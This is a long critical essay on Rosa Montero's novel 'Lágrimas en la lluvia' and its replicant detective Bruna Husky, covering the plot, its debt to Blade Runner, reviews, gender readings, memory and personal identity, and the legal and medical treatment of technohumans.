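# Rosa Montero's "Lágrimas en la lluvia" ("Tears in Rain") and the Replicant Detective Bruna Husky

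## The novel, its plot and its debt to "Blade Runner"

*Lágrimas en la lluvia* (2011), in English *Tears in Rain*, is a science-fiction detective novel by the Spanish writer Rosa Montero. It takes place in Madrid in 2109, under a world government called the United States of the Earth. Its heroine, the private detective Bruna Husky, is an artificial human who knows roughly when she will die and counts the days. Three more novels about her have followed, the latest in 2025, according to Barcelona City Council's *Rosa Montero*.

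Montero was born in Madrid in 1951. She has written for the newspaper *El País* since 1976 and has done more than 2,000 interviews there, according to *Tears in Rain by Rosa Montero* (Ramón García, 2024). Her first novel, *Crónica del desamor*, came out in 1979, and in 2017 she won the National Prize for Spanish Letters. Most of her books are mainstream fiction, though SF Encyclopedia's *Montero, Rosa* lists several earlier fantasies, including *Temblor* (1990), in which a mist slowly devours the world.

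Seix Barral published *Lágrimas en la lluvia* in Barcelona in March 2011. Lilit Žekulin Thwaites's English translation followed in 2012 from Amazon Crossing, Amazon's imprint for translated books. *Prosopografía y etopeya en el personaje de Bruna Husky de Rosa Montero* (Cuadra, 2022) puts sales in Spain alone at more than 40,000 copies and mentions a 2011 graphic novel adapted by Damián Campanario and drawn by Alessandro Valdrighi. The artist Noke Yuiza also made a virtual installation based on the book for a 2012 show at the Brera Academy in Milan, according to *Cine, televisión, teatro, ópera, arte*, a list on Montero's website.

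### What a technohuman is

In the novel's invented history, plans to explore and mine Mars and two of Saturn's moons created a demand for workers who could withstand the conditions there. In 2053 a Brazilian bioengineering firm, Vitae, supplied them. They were organisms developed from stem cells, matured quickly in a laboratory and practically identical to human beings, according to a passage from the novel quoted in Morera's *Metaficcionalidad y detectives cibernéticos* (2022). Vitae sold them under the name "Homolab", but the public preferred "replicant", a word from an old film, and soon shortened it to "rep". The polite term is "technohuman".

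A technohuman is made of flesh, with no machinery, and takes fourteen months to grow in a laboratory. It comes to life with the body of a 25-year-old and an implanted memory of a childhood that never took place. The only obvious outward sign of its origin is its vertical pupils, like a cat's. Vitae's successors make technohumans for mining, combat and calculation, and used to make them for pleasure as well. A combat technohuman must serve two years in the military and is then free to earn a living. About ten years after activation, every technohuman develops a massive cancer, the Total Techno Tumour (TTT), and dies within weeks. Morera at one point gives their life expectancy as 25 or 35 years, but this seems to confuse the age of the body with the time lived, since the body starts at 25 and dies at about 35, after ten years of life.

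Bruna is a combat model who has completed her service. She is 1.90 metres tall and shaves her head, and a thin tattooed line forms a loop down the front of her body and up the back. She drinks too much white wine. She nursed her partner Merlín, a calculation technohuman, until he died of the tumour.

### The plot

The novel begins: "Bruna awoke with a start and remembered that she was going to die ..." It is early evening, she has a hangover, and she calculates, as she does every day, that she has four years, three months and twenty-nine days left. Her neighbour Cata Caín, also a technohuman, has come to see her. David Hebblethwaite's review in the online magazine Strange Horizons summarises what follows. Caín attacks Bruna without provocation, accuses her of kidnapping a human being and turning her into a replicant, then gouges out her own eye and dies of the injury. It emerges that somebody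 had given Caín a doctored memory implant.

Her death is one of a series. Myriam Chi leads the Radical Replicant Movement, a political organisation that fights for technohumans, and she has received a video in which a technohuman butchers her. Chi believes the sender is also behind the killings, and she hires Bruna, who badly needs a client, to find out who it is.

The inquiry brings two men into Bruna's life, and she trusts neither. Paul Lizard is a human police inspector who talks slowly and is even taller than Bruna and twice as broad. He treats her as a suspect for most of the book, follows her and twice saves her from attackers. Pablo Nopal is a former memorist, a licensed writer of implanted memories. He lost that profession when he was suspected of murdering a rich uncle. He now writes novels and is looking for the last technohuman he wrote a past for, who turns out to be Bruna.

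Bruna's one old friend is Yiannis Liberopoulos, an archivist still mourning a son who died almost forty-nine years ago. Yiannis edits articles for the Central Archive, the official record of history, and notices that somebody is altering them to turn humans against technohumans. He loses his job for complaining. Bruna looks for the culprits among the human supremacists. She hides her pupils behind green lenses, puts on an ash-blonde wig and padded underwear, and enters the Human Supremacist Party's circle as a human woman named Annie Heart.

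Then Bruna herself falls victim to one of the doctored implants. According to François (2025), in *Los arquetipos femeninos en Lágrimas en la lluvia, de Rosa Montero*, the implants make each female technohuman who carries one believe that she is a mother and that her child is in danger, and she will commit an act of terror for the child's sake. Bruna's child is a small boy called Gummy. She is about to carry out an attack when Lizard and Nopal, working together for once, talk her out of the delusion. The cure is horrible because she has to recall each memory (the boy's weight in her arms, his first steps, the summer afternoon when he ate an ant) and tell herself that it never happened until the image breaks up. Beneath the last false memory she finds a real one, Merlín's death, which brings her back to herself.

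A woman called RoyRoy makes the implants, and François explains her motive most clearly. After the authorities closed RoyRoy's laboratory, her sixteen-year-old son slipped in to rescue her files, and the security guards shot him dead. The guards were combat technohumans, "like you", as somebody tells Bruna. Bruna connects the gouged eyes with this grief, and shudders at how sick the woman is. But François calls RoyRoy the mere tool of an interplanetary racist conspiracy, which Ramón García says aims to enforce human superiority over the replicants. Cuadra observes that the crimes Bruna investigates, here and in the sequels, always lead back to one of two small dictatorships on artificial worlds, the religious Labari and the communist Cosmos, neither of which admits technohumans.

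Bruna survives, though she still faces the tumour. She and Lizard, whom a technohuman named Maitena had adopted as a child, become lovers. In one of the last scenes, she presses her palms against the glass of a tank where a cloned polar bear is swimming, and for a moment sees herself in the water beside it.

### What Montero took from Dick and Scott

The novel draws on two earlier works. In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), a bounty hunter, Rick Deckard, kills androids who have escaped to an Earth poisoned by war. They pass for human, so he identifies them with a test of empathy, above all empathy with animals. Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) adapted the story, renamed the androids replicants and added a speech that their leader, Roy Batty, gives on a rooftop in the rain just before he dies. He lists what he has seen and says that all of it will vanish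 "like tears in rain".

Montero has never hidden her debt to *Blade Runner*. She told Germán Hesles, who quotes her in *Bruna Husky*, that the film was a modern myth and that she had taken Dick's two most powerful ideas, a set date of death and implanted memories. The novel also takes from the film its city of neon and poverty and its mixture of science fiction with hard-boiled American detective fiction, in which a solitary, hard-drinking investigator keeps a private code of honour in a corrupt town. Ramón García sees Deckard as a twenty-first-century version of Raymond Chandler's detective Philip Marlowe, and Bruna as a twenty-second-century one.

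Montero cleverly puts the film inside the novel. In 2109 people still watch *Blade Runner* as an antique, and replicants take their name from it. Bruna knows Batty's speech by heart but thinks the film portrays her kind poorly. In the passage Morera quotes, she reflects that Batty bows his head and dies "so easily", like an electrical appliance that someone unplugs, with none of the torment of TTT. She still finds his speech a marvellous account of how little a life leaves behind. She then remembers a night in Scotland, where she and Merlín had gone for his last two months. Rain drummed on the window while he dozed beside her, and there was a strange peace in the pain. Montero keeps Scott's dying replicant, witness and rain, but she replaces the quick, theatrical death with a slow one in bed, and the witness is no longer an enemy.

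*Blade Runner* is a film in Bruna's universe, so Cuadra cannot be right that Montero places her explicitly in the film's fictional universe. Hebblethwaite is more accurate in treating the film as a general point of reference that prepares the reader for a certain sort of future and has no stronger link with the story. The differences between the two works are large, and most of them follow from Montero's decision to make the detective a replicant. Deckard hunts replicants, while Bruna is, as Cuadra puts it well, Batty and Deckard in one person.

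Bruna knows she is a replicant, so the novel drops the film's central riddle of whether the detective is one. Scott hints in the closing moments that Deckard may be a replicant, and the replicant Rachael has false memories that hide from her what she is. Nobody deceives Bruna about her nature, except during the episode with Gummy, because every technohuman's implanted memory includes a scene in which the parents reveal the truth. She is occupied instead with how to live with a past she knows is fiction and with knowing when she will die. Her lifespan is ten years to Batty's four, but the extra time does not console her.

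The novel also changes the replicants' legal status. Scott's replicants are slaves, and a policeman may "retire", or kill, any he finds on Earth. Montero's are free after their service and can work, marry and hold a detective's licence, though many humans loathe them. Cuadra notes that Scott shows corporations, policemen and replicants but no politicians, whereas Bruna lives in a constitutional democracy and defends it. One message of the novel, Montero told Hesles, is that democracy is still the least bad system.

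Dick's androids give themselves away because they feel nothing for animals, but in Montero's books the character who identifies most with animals is the replicant. This is Montero's one outright reversal of Dick, and *Human and Nonhuman Intersections in Rosa Montero's Bruna Husky Novels* (Sanz, 2017) describes it best. After the Arctic ice melted and wild polar bears drowned, bioengineers rebuilt Melba, the bear in the tank, from stored tissue, using a technique like the one that produces technohumans. She and Bruna are about the same age. Sanz also points to the names Husky and Lizard, and to the human drunk who tells Bruna that people will exterminate her kind "just like rats". He already sees her as an animal, and she goes to stand beside one. Dick's test would have trouble detecting Bruna, but the contrast with his androids has limits. She is rude at first to the small alien pet she takes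 in, and what she feels for Melba is largely recognition of her own case.

### How good a novel is it?

The first English-language reviews were mostly poor. Publishers Weekly's *Tears in Rain* (2012), which gets Montero's surname wrong, called the book "disappointing" and criticized its heavy-handed prose and clumsy exposition. M. A. Orthofer gave it a B- in the Complete Review's *Tears in Rain*. Orthofer thought the science fiction was solid and the existential predicament intriguing, but grew tired of following Bruna around and felt the larger picture behind the crimes stayed unclear for too long.

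Hebblethwaite went further and made the most specific objections. He complained that Bruna hardly detects anything, because people simply hand her information at one meeting after another. He also thought Montero unmasks the villain with a gimmick, putting her in a scene under an unfamiliar name and only later revealing that she is a character the reader already knows. He called Bruna herself "largely an empty vessel". He suspected that a flat translation was partly to blame, but he blamed the structure more. On his blog, David's Book World (2013), he wrote more bluntly that "Tears in Rain is not a good book."

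Karin Kross's review in Reactor, an online science fiction and fantasy magazine, is more mixed. She too disliked the stilted dialogue, the hurried ending and the archive extracts, each of which brings the story to a halt. Orthofer had thought the archive a clever way to fill in the background. But Bruna interested Kross. She turns up late and hung over, and after one night of drinking discovers that she has shared her bed with an alien. Kross concedes that Bruna is hard to like but sees a lot of potential in her, and thinks it a pity that the book "doesn't quite deliver on its promise".

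Spanish reviewers were kinder. In a March 2011 review excerpted by the Complete Review, Lluis Satorras praised a complete and dense world with an overwhelming air of reality, and said that the emotion takes hold from the first moment. His review appeared in *El País*, Montero's own newspaper, which is a reason to discount it a little. In 2015 the same paper's Jordi Costa, quoted by Cuadra, judged that Montero's futuristic fiction worked better as crime writing than as science fiction, because Bruna thinks like a twentieth-century social democrat. Orthofer held the opposite opinion. According to the publisher's note on NetGalley, *World Literature Today* included the translation among its 75 notable translations of 2012.

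Cuadra, who works from the Spanish, makes a similar complaint about the plot, so such complaints don't come only from reading the novel in English. He finds the conspiracy politically convenient and far too weak to hold the reader's attention. The United States of the Earth is riddled with poverty, pollution and corporate power, yet the crimes turn out to be the work of foreigners from two tiny states. Cuadra compares the difference in size to that between Liechtenstein and China. He argues that the mystery is so weak that the love affair has to supply the suspense, and that the real climax is Bruna's first night with Lizard.

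### Bruna as a woman

Scholars disagree about that love affair. Cuadra bases his argument on classical rhetoric's distinction between portraying a person's appearance and portraying their character. In appearance, Bruna is conventionally masculine. She is tall, muscular, flat-chested, violent, sterile and sexually direct, and even her memories come from a man. Cuadra says Montero has made her "a man with a vagina". But he finds the opposite in her character. Bruna dreams of a love that will defeat death, lets a bigger and better-connected man spy on her for her own good, and needs him to save her life. Cuadra considers her an interesting but failed attempt to portray an independent woman.

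Pilar Martínez-Quiroga, in a 2018 article cited by François, reads the same book as a "feminist dystopia" in which gender is a social construction with no basis in biology. Her best evidence is the Gummy episode, in which someone plants in Bruna a motherhood she did not choose, to control her actions, and she tears it out. Martínez-Quiroga thinks this dramatises how patriarchy has used motherhood as a weapon against women.

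François asks how Montero uses stereotypes, without judging whether the novel is feminist. A writer may use them straight, as pulp fiction does, attack them, or take a middle course that lets the reader enjoy recognising them. François thinks Montero takes the middle course. Bruna is at different times the femme fatale, Lara Croft (the heroine of the *Tomb Raider* video games), the damsel in distress and the chaotic single woman of romantic comedy. She is also Cinderella when Lizard picks up a shoe she has lost in a fight and fits it on her foot, an allusion the reader is supposed to notice. François treats the romance as one more popular genre that Montero has mixed in with the detective story and the science fiction, and rejects Cuadra's conclusion that love turns Bruna into a traditional woman.

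Cuadra overstates his case in at least one respect, when he says that Bruna never shows her desire for Lizard and never takes the initiative. In the scene he regards as the climax, she rips off her own clothes and tries to rip off his, until he begs her to slow down. Montero is also aware of the pattern he objects to. When Bruna lets Lizard make decisions for her after a beating, she tells herself that this is not good at all and notes that her pleasure in her docility is perverse.

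The rescues are harder to explain away. A reader can recognise the Cinderella reference and enjoy the joke, but Lizard still keeps arriving in time to save Bruna. Hebblethwaite, who was not defending a theory of gender, also had the impression of a capable heroine who has to rely on men to solve her problems.

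## Implanted memories and whether they make a person

The most important of those rescues stops Bruna from committing a massacre, and it is possible only because Pablo Nopal wrote her childhood memories. Every technohuman has an author who wrote theirs.

### How a technohuman gets a past

According to Dale Pratt's *Vidas virtuales, memorias postizas*, a memorist invents about 500 scenes from a childhood with a family. The technohuman also receives photographs, holograms, recordings and old toys to back up these memories. Montero doesn't explain the technique, but she is precise about the rules. Under the Law of Artificial Memory of 2101, every set of memories is unique, and nobody may alter it once it is in place. Every set also includes some version of the Revelation Scene, which people call the dance of the phantoms. In this scene, when the child is about fourteen, the parents reveal that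 the child is a technohuman and that they themselves are mere shadows, a crackle of neurons.

The official reason for giving technohumans a past appears in an archive article that Yiannis is editing. Scientific research has supposedly shown that humans and technohumans live together much better if the technohumans have a past, and that memories make technohumans more stable. Better coexistence mostly benefits everyone other than the technohumans. Both the Radical Replicant Movement and several supremacist groups have challenged the law in court.

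Montero's technohumans take comfort in their childhood memories even though the Revelation Scene in those memories shows them that the childhood is false. This is odd, since a happy childhood would presumably be more comforting to someone who believed in it, as Rachael does in *Blade Runner*. Nearly all technohumans keep the artificially aged souvenirs. The narrator compares them to paraplegics who put on virtual-reality glasses and dream of walking. They know the truth and are happy, or at least less unhappy. Bruna, who has no taste for sentiment, destroyed her family photographs and the hologram of her grandmother's hundred-and-first birthday. But she couldn't throw away the collar of her childhood dog, Zarco, or a picture of herself at about five, with eyes already as tired and sad as they are now.

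Dealers also sell illegal extra memories, or *memas*. The user puts the thin end of a pistol-like device up the nose, and it takes measurements, works out a trajectory, beeps and fires. Juan Carlos Martín, in *El universo poshumano de Lágrimas en la lluvia*, quotes a dealer's instructions to Bruna and notes that the vocabulary borrows heavily from hard drugs. People take a "shot" or a "dose" of memory, and Bruna has been tempted on more than one night. The pathologist who opens Cata Caín's skull finds a tiny blue disc with no registration number. The memory that somebody later forces on Bruna is harder to trace because it consists of salt crystals that dissolve in the body within hours.

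Humans, by contrast, pay franchises such as Memofree to remove real memories. Some customers return every month to erase an unpleasant argument, a lover they regret or a party where they failed to shine, and Ramón García notes that the habit can become addictive. Technohumans, however, commit an offence if they tamper with the memories a stranger invented for them. Martín thinks the law's name echoes Spain's Law of Historical Memory, which dealt with the victims of the Civil War and of Franco's dictatorship.

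### Is Bruna nobody?

Bruna never sets out in full the argument that torments her, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A person consists of her memories.
2. Bruna's memories are inventions.
3. So Bruna is nobody, or at best a copy of whoever supplied the memories.

Nopal copied his own memories into the set he wrote for Bruna. It was his last, and it had more scenes than usual, and more vivid ones. To find her, he works through a list of technohumans, sleeping with combat models and crossing them off. They meet at an exhibition on the history of fraud, when Bruna doesn't yet know that her memories are copied from his. In an exchange that Morera quotes, he is surprised that the subject bores her, and she asks whether he expected her to like it because she too is "a copy, an imitation" of a human being.

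Pratt connects the first premise with the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. In Pratt's summary, Locke held that memory is necessary and sufficient for personal identity. On this view, if a woman remembers doing something as a girl, she is the person who did it, and if she can't remember it, she isn't.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of the following century, replied with a story about a brave officer. A boy gets a beating for stealing apples. As a young officer he captures an enemy standard, and he still remembers the beating. As an old general he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the beating. By Locke's rule the general is the officer, and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. That is impossible, since if A is the same person as B, and B the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. Identity can't fade along the way as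 memory does, so they are not the same relation. Strictly, Reid showed that Locke's rule contradicts itself, though Pratt takes him to have shown that the boy and the general are one person. Locke's defenders repair the rule by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories, in which a person at each stage of life remembers something of the stage before.

Yiannis is Montero's version of the old general. His memories of his dead son, Edú, have worn away. When he pictures himself at twenty-odd, playing with the boy, he seems to be remembering a friend he lost touch with long ago. He knows his body has replaced all its cells since then, so he can't find the young father there either. Only memory connects him to that man, and he wonders how his past would differ from a dream if he lost that connection. Yiannis is losing his real son a second time, while Bruna's memory of a dog that never existed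 remains perfectly clear.

Reid's objection refutes the first premise as it stands, but it doesn't help Bruna much, because no chain of memories, however long, leads back from her to a real little girl. A better reply is that Locke was asking what makes someone the same person at two different times. Bruna is not the same person as anyone who existed before her activation, nearly six years ago, but she can still be a person whose life has been short. Locke thought of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times, and Bruna, who counts her remaining days every day, plainly fits that description.

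The second premise holds only for Bruna's childhood. Martín stresses that she has since gathered memories of her own, many of which she would rather not have. She fought in wars and watched Merlín die. She tries to suppress these memories, but a fried-seaweed sandwich is enough to bring back his face, deformed by the disease.

One character denies that anybody's memories are much better than implanted ones. In the English translation, the character says, "All memories are lies. We all invent the past," and asks whether their own parents were really as they now remember them. Strange Horizons attributes the line only to "a human character", but the speaker is probably the psychologist Pratt identifies, who is talking to Bruna about her parents.

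As a general claim, the reply goes too far. The psychologist's parents existed, and a photograph or a sister could correct a wrong memory of them. Bruna can't misremember her mother, because her mother never existed. But the psychologist makes a stronger point in the same conversation. When Bruna says that her parents' love was a lie, the psychologist answers that the love is real, and that her despair is real because her affection is. Bruna calls her affection a mirage, but I think most readers will feel she is mistaken, since she feels it now, whatever its object.

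Bruna's memories are copied from Nopal's. Martín writes that she lives "the memory of another", and Bruna comes to feel the same. In one dizzying moment she senses Nopal inside her as a frightened child, and feels disgust mixed with tenderness. But having his memories doesn't make her Nopal. He is still alive, so if it did, there would be two of him, and they would disagree about whether life is worth having. Nopal loathes life and envies technohumans their desperation to go on living. Pratt speculates that technohumans could become immortal by recording their memories for a new body, and compares this to the copy of Nopal's memories in Bruna. But that copy doesn't extend Nopal's life, and he will still die even if Bruna remembers his past.

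### Caín's eye and Bruna's son

Cata Caín is three years old, or twenty-eight counting the years she never lived. She does administrative work and has rented her flat for eleven months. It contains no souvenirs, which Bruna takes as a sign of despair. Bruna first guesses that Caín went looking for a memory she could believe in and bought a bad one.

The implant gives Caín memories of a human life and a child, and Martín explains that it is meant to delete her Revelation Scene. Bruna tells her to look in the mirror at her vertical pupils, which should prove that she is a technohuman. But Caín remembers being human, so she takes her eyes for more of the technohumans' "disgusting implants" and tears one out. The act is mad, but it follows from her memories. Martín observes that her identity now lies in her brain and no longer in her appearance. If sincere memories were enough to make a person,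 Caín would be right that she is human, but no reader is tempted to agree with her, because the human mother she remembers being never existed.

Bruna's own false memory is more elaborate. Gummy is two and a half, and his captors will torture him unless she kills a crowd of people with poison gas. *Ontología del tiempo y problemas identitarios desde el ciberpunk/steampunk español* (Calzón García, 2020) explains that in such stories generally, memory can absorb invented experiences as though they had been real, and this is why the implant works. But it doesn't work completely, because even while she believes in Gummy, Bruna is torn between her duty to carry out the mission and her horror at the killing. The duty comes from the implant, but the horror is presumably her own, so something of Bruna has survived the change of memories.

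Nopal stops Bruna by taking her back to her dance of the phantoms. If she is a technohuman, she can't have borne a child. Martín notes the paradox that Nopal defeats one set of fictions with another that is "no less fictitious", and concludes that the original and doctored memories do not differ in kind, in their power to move her or in their value as knowledge.

He is right that implanted memories are powerful, but wrong about their value as knowledge. Bruna's original set includes the Revelation Scene, which lets her recognize the rest as fiction. The doctored set works only if that scene is suppressed. Nopal's cure succeeds because the scene, though its parents and their conversation with her are invented, correctly tells Bruna that she is a technohuman.

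This suggests that a promising test of which memories are hers is whether they survive her finding out where they came from. Bruna has known for years that there was no dog, and she keeps the collar. Her memory of Gummy breaks up once she makes herself admit that he never existed. The original memories have also had nearly six years to become entangled with things she has actually done, while Gummy has no connection with anything in her life. Truth can't be the test, or she would have to give up Zarco along with Gummy. It also isn't enough that the original set came first, since a criminal could have implanted false memories on the day of her activation.

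Bruna didn't choose the memories she has come to accept, and Nopal, who wrote them, can still use them to change her mind. He does this to prevent a massacre, but it is uncomfortable that he has so much power over another adult.

Martín captures this discomfort by describing false memories as parasitoids, parasites that live inside a host and eventually destroy it. The description fits both Caín and the technohuman who, three days later, kills two others and drives a knife into his own eye. Martín extends it to the licensed memorists, as invaders who get to live on in somebody else's head. The comparison is weaker there, because a parasite harms its host, whereas Bruna's original memories, painful as they are, help to save her. It still describes Nopal's motives well.

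### "My actions and my days"

Early in the book, Bruna answers the argument by telling herself that she is not her memory, which she knows is fake: "I am my actions and my days." Her answer rejects the first premise. A technohuman's actions are as real as anyone's, and Bruna always keeps an exact count of her days.

Pratt builds his reading on this answer. He thinks the novel explores several theories of the self, including ones based on memory, the body and the soul, and settles on a performative one, in which a person makes herself by acting. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that people produce gender by repeatedly behaving in certain ways. For him, Bruna's formula is only half the solution. She fails to see at the exhibition of frauds that she is the main exhibit, and she grasps only at the end that her life is a work of art and that she can be the artist.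 Friendship and love with her odd group of companions complete this self-creation.

This is an attractive account of how Bruna learns to live, but Pratt treats two questions as one. Butler's theory concerns categories. It may well explain what makes someone count as a technohuman or a woman, but not what makes Bruna the same technohuman from one year to the next. Pratt also concludes that Bruna becomes truly human by loving, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that such categories are social constructions, and she had already loved Merlín years before the story begins.

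The Gummy episode poses a serious problem for Bruna's formula that she is simply her actions. If she had released the gas, the formula would have made her a mass murderer, even though she would have acted on a belief that somebody had fired into her head. Calzón García relays the argument that we need a continuing identity to hold people responsible for their past actions. We also need to know whether the act was theirs, which depends partly on where their reasons came from. People act on what they remember, so Bruna can't separate her actions from her memory as cleanly as she would like. Her formula should instead say that she is the actions she would still accept as her own after learning the truth.

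Hebblethwaite would say that very little of this is in the novel, whose exploration of memory he found superficial. He quotes Bruna's formula and the line about all memories being lies, and comments that this is fine as far as it goes, "but it goes no further". He makes an exception for a few late scenes that cast doubt on Bruna's own perceptions, but complains that they end too quickly. Pratt, by contrast, calls the novel a profound study of identity.

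Hebblethwaite is right about the dialogue. The characters state positions on memory and then return to the plot, and Pratt, not the novel, brings in Locke and Reid. But Montero does much of her thinking about memory through incidents, and Hebblethwaite gives her too little credit for them. Caín's reasoning about her eyes and Yiannis's fading picture of his son are test cases, whether or not any character discusses them that way. The best may be Zarco's collar, which Montero covers in part of one sentence.

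## A ten-year life, legal rights and hatred of technohumans

When Cata Caín tears out her eye, Bruna calls for medical help, and the man who answers asks whether the victim is human or technohuman. Bruna tells him the question is unconstitutional. Fifty years earlier he could have asked it freely, because technohumans were slaves.

### From slaves to citizens

*Lagrimas primeras paginas* (Montero, 2011), an extract from the novel on Montero's website, gives the legal history in an archive article that Yiannis is editing. By 2057, four years after the first Homolabs went on sale, there were four specialised models, and none had any rights. In 2060 a platoon of combat replicants went to Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, to put down a revolt of miners who were also replicants. The soldiers changed sides and murdered every human in the colony. The revolt spread and became the rep war, which lasted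 sixteen months.

The replicants were heavily outnumbered but stronger, tougher and cleverer than the average human. In the autumn of 2061 Gabriel Morlay, a replicant philosopher and social reformer, became their leader and proposed a truce. A radical human faction wanted to concede nothing and keep fighting until the replicants died off, since they then lived only about five years. Other humans campaigned for a settlement, and their opponents called them *chuparreps*, roughly "rep-suckers". The rebels had also captured several production lines and were making more replicants, which helped their case. The two sides signed the Moon Pact in February 2062. Morlay, who had devised it, had died a few days earlier, when his own short lifespan ended.

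The pact granted the rebels some rights in exchange for peace. Leone (2017), in *Trans-species Collaborations in Response to Social, Economic, and Environmental Violence*, writes that it gave them full civil rights, but according to the archive article, those came thirty-six years later, after riots in Dublin, Chicago and Nairobi. The Constitution of 2098, the first of the United States of the Earth, recognised the same rights for technohumans as for humans. Its drafters also introduced the word "technohuman", because "replicant" had become an insult. Myriam Chi's Radical Replicant Movement has since reclaimed the insult. Chi says that she would rather be a rep than a human, or even a technohuman.

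Hebblethwaite, in Strange Horizons, found the story one imagines from the archive passages more vigorous than the story they support, and the rep war supports his view. The novel begins in January 2109 and technohumans live for about ten years, so hardly any of them can remember the year they became equal citizens, let alone the war, though plenty of humans can. Montero leaves the reader to notice this oddity.

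### Equal rights, with exceptions

Technohumans still face one open legal inequality, a ban on entering the orbiting states, Cosmos and Labari. Sanz writes that they also lack equal rights on Earth. Her claim contradicts the Constitution, but she has a point, because special regulations apply only to technohumans. A committee with equal numbers of humans and technohumans decides each year how many to create and for what work. Gestation is expensive, so each technohuman owes the company that made it up to two years' labour, and leaves with a modest settlement payment. Two years is a fifth of a technohuman's life, equivalent to sixteen years for a human who lives to eighty.

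Some people in the novel argue that making technohumans as slaves was wrong, so the plants that produce them should close. Technohumans call this genocide. Morlay answered that what has once existed can't return to limbo, and that his people, like all living things, want to go on living. Strictly, his reply confuses the survival of a kind with the survival of its members, since stopping production would kill nobody. But technohumans can't have children, so closing the plants would affect them as compulsory sterilisation would affect a human people, and they would be gone in about a decade.

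Technohumans are often treated unequally despite the law. Sex between humans and technohumans used to be illegal and is now legal but frowned upon. In *Los límites de la otredad en Lágrimas en la lluvia*, Pardo-Fernández (2017) quotes a scene in which Bruna suddenly feels sure that a hotel clerk will tell her there are no rooms. She imagines an Earth where reps can't enter hotels or travel in the same trams as humans, then recalls that discrimination between species is "still" illegal. Pardo-Fernández says Bruna is disguised as a human here, which is hard to reconcile with the fear and hatred she senses in front of her.

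The inequality continues after death. Konstantinova writes in *Posthumanism in Rosa Montero’s Lágrimas en la lluvia* (2017) that humans in the second novel have lavish funerals, while technohumans go to giant crematoria that sell their metal parts for artificial limbs. Sanz notes that at one human funeral, twenty combat technohumans wait outside as bodyguards, like well-trained dogs.

Other humans express their hatred openly. A policeman in the second novel says that reps who can't control themselves will have to be put down like mad dogs. A milder speaker, whom Pardo-Fernández quotes, wishes the reps no harm and doesn't want anyone to lynch them, but asks why they can't go away and build a floating world of their own.

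### Why do technohumans die so young?

In *Blade Runner*, the makers of the replicants limited them to four years of life as a safeguard. Montero's technohumans die early because of TTT, an unsolved defect in which the cells of a body aged about thirty-five start to divide far too fast. Scientists have doubled the lifespan since the war, from five years to ten, but have got no further. The short life suited the humans who wanted to wait for the rebels to die, but nothing in the archive article suggests that anybody designed it.

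Bruna can't know the day her tumour will come, because the article gives only an approximate age of thirty-five. Ramón García writes that technohumans await a specific date, but the exact count Bruna wakes up to is her own ritual, and the narrator calls it a mania. De Sena (2024), in *La vida después del Antropoceno*, finds the countdown more than ten times in the novel and thinks that other technohumans worry less. But Pablo Nopal envies the desperation of all technohumans, which suggests otherwise. Bruna also has a particular reason to count, because she saw Merlín through his last, excruciating days. Ramón García describes the disease as tumours that grow inside the body until it collapses.

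Technohumans are 15% of the population, but less than 1% of the medical research budget goes to finding a cure for TTT. They presumably benefit from some of the other research, but a rough calculation shows how extreme the neglect is. If their numbers are steady and each lives for ten years, a tenth of them die every year, which is 1.5% of the whole population. If humans live to eighty, human deaths come to about 1.1% of the population a year. TTT would then kill more people than all causes of human death combined. Pollution shortens many human lives in the novel, so the real gap would be smaller, but TTT would still be by far the most common single cause of death.

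Konstantinova mentions rumours that TTT would be treatable if the government paid for the research. Ramón García writes that, near the end of the novel, Bruna learns that some replicants have lived for up to three decades and that scientists don't research TTT because there is no profit in it. He paraphrases the passage and doesn't name her informant. He must mean three decades after activation, since a thirty-year-old body is normal for a technohuman. That contradicts the first chapter, in which the narrator states that all reps are between twenty-five and thirty-five, so presumably Bruna has believed something false, or someone has kept the truth from her. A few long-lived replicants wouldn't prove that a cure is possible, but a serious researcher would want to examine them first.

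A cure would be unprofitable because technohumans, who make up 15% of the population and would surely pay anything for one, have very little money. A technohuman starts with the settlement payment and has about eight years to earn and save. Even Bruna, who has a profession, can barely find a client.

### Who should the ambulance collect first?

The man who asks Bruna the unconstitutional question works for Samaritans, the only civic association that treats people without insurance. It is always overwhelmed. He has already asked the victim's age, and Bruna has said thirty. After she refuses to say whether Caín is human there is a short silence, and she realises that her refusal has told him. He promises to come as soon as possible. Everyone knows that Samaritans gives priority to humans. This is illegal, and Bruna is furious, but "the worst bit", she thinks, is that it makes some sense. Her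 reasoning is roughly:

1. A medical service that can't treat everybody should first treat those who have longest to live.
2. Technohumans have less time to live than humans.
3. So the service should treat humans first.

Bruna compares a human woman who could live another fifty years with a technohuman who may have only a few months. This is the most favourable example for the argument, but Caín, the technohuman in front of her, is three years old and has about seven years left. Most technohumans do have less time left than most humans, but a newly activated one can expect to outlive a human of ninety, so a rule that sorts patients by species will sometimes save the person with less time. If years of life are what count, the man should ask how many years the patient has left. He could estimate that more accurately from a technohuman's activation date than from a human's age.

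The first premise is a respectable view in medical ethics, but so is the rival "fair innings" view, which holds that everybody has a claim to a reasonable span of life and that those who have had the least of it should come first. Caín has had three years, so on this view she should go ahead of almost any adult human in Madrid.

Another objection is that technohumans die young partly because so little money goes to keeping them alive. Society neglects their disease, then cites their short lives as a reason to neglect them again in an emergency. This doesn't quite refute the argument, since the man at Samaritans can't change the research budget that evening, and Caín has seven years left whoever is to blame. But it shows how dangerous the first premise is in an unjust society. Ramón García says that the poor in the novel's polluted zones live half as long as other people. By the same reasoning,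 a clinic should treat a child from a clean district before a child from a polluted one, and Bruna probably wouldn't see the sense in that.

The objection is only as strong as the evidence that research would lengthen technohumans' lives. Their lifespan has doubled since the war, which is good evidence, and the thirty-year survivors would be better evidence.

Bruna's own reaction doesn't go beyond bitterness, and she then turns her anger on Caín for coming to her flat to do this. Montero wrote the scene for readers who had universal public health care. The Spanish government cut back that entitlement in 2012, the year after the book came out.

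### How to manufacture a hatred

The conspirators' two methods support each other. The forced implants produce real killers, whose crimes appear on the news, and the falsified Central Archive gives readers who look up technohuman history reasons to expect such crimes. Ramón García explains that a huge private corporation, PPK, owns the archive, although the world government has full voting rights on its board. He leaves open whether the owners know what is going on. The page on which Yiannis works carries a warning that intruders face up to twenty years in prison. Its heading labels the text the "Modifiable Version", whereas the law forbids anyone to alter a technohuman's invented childhood.

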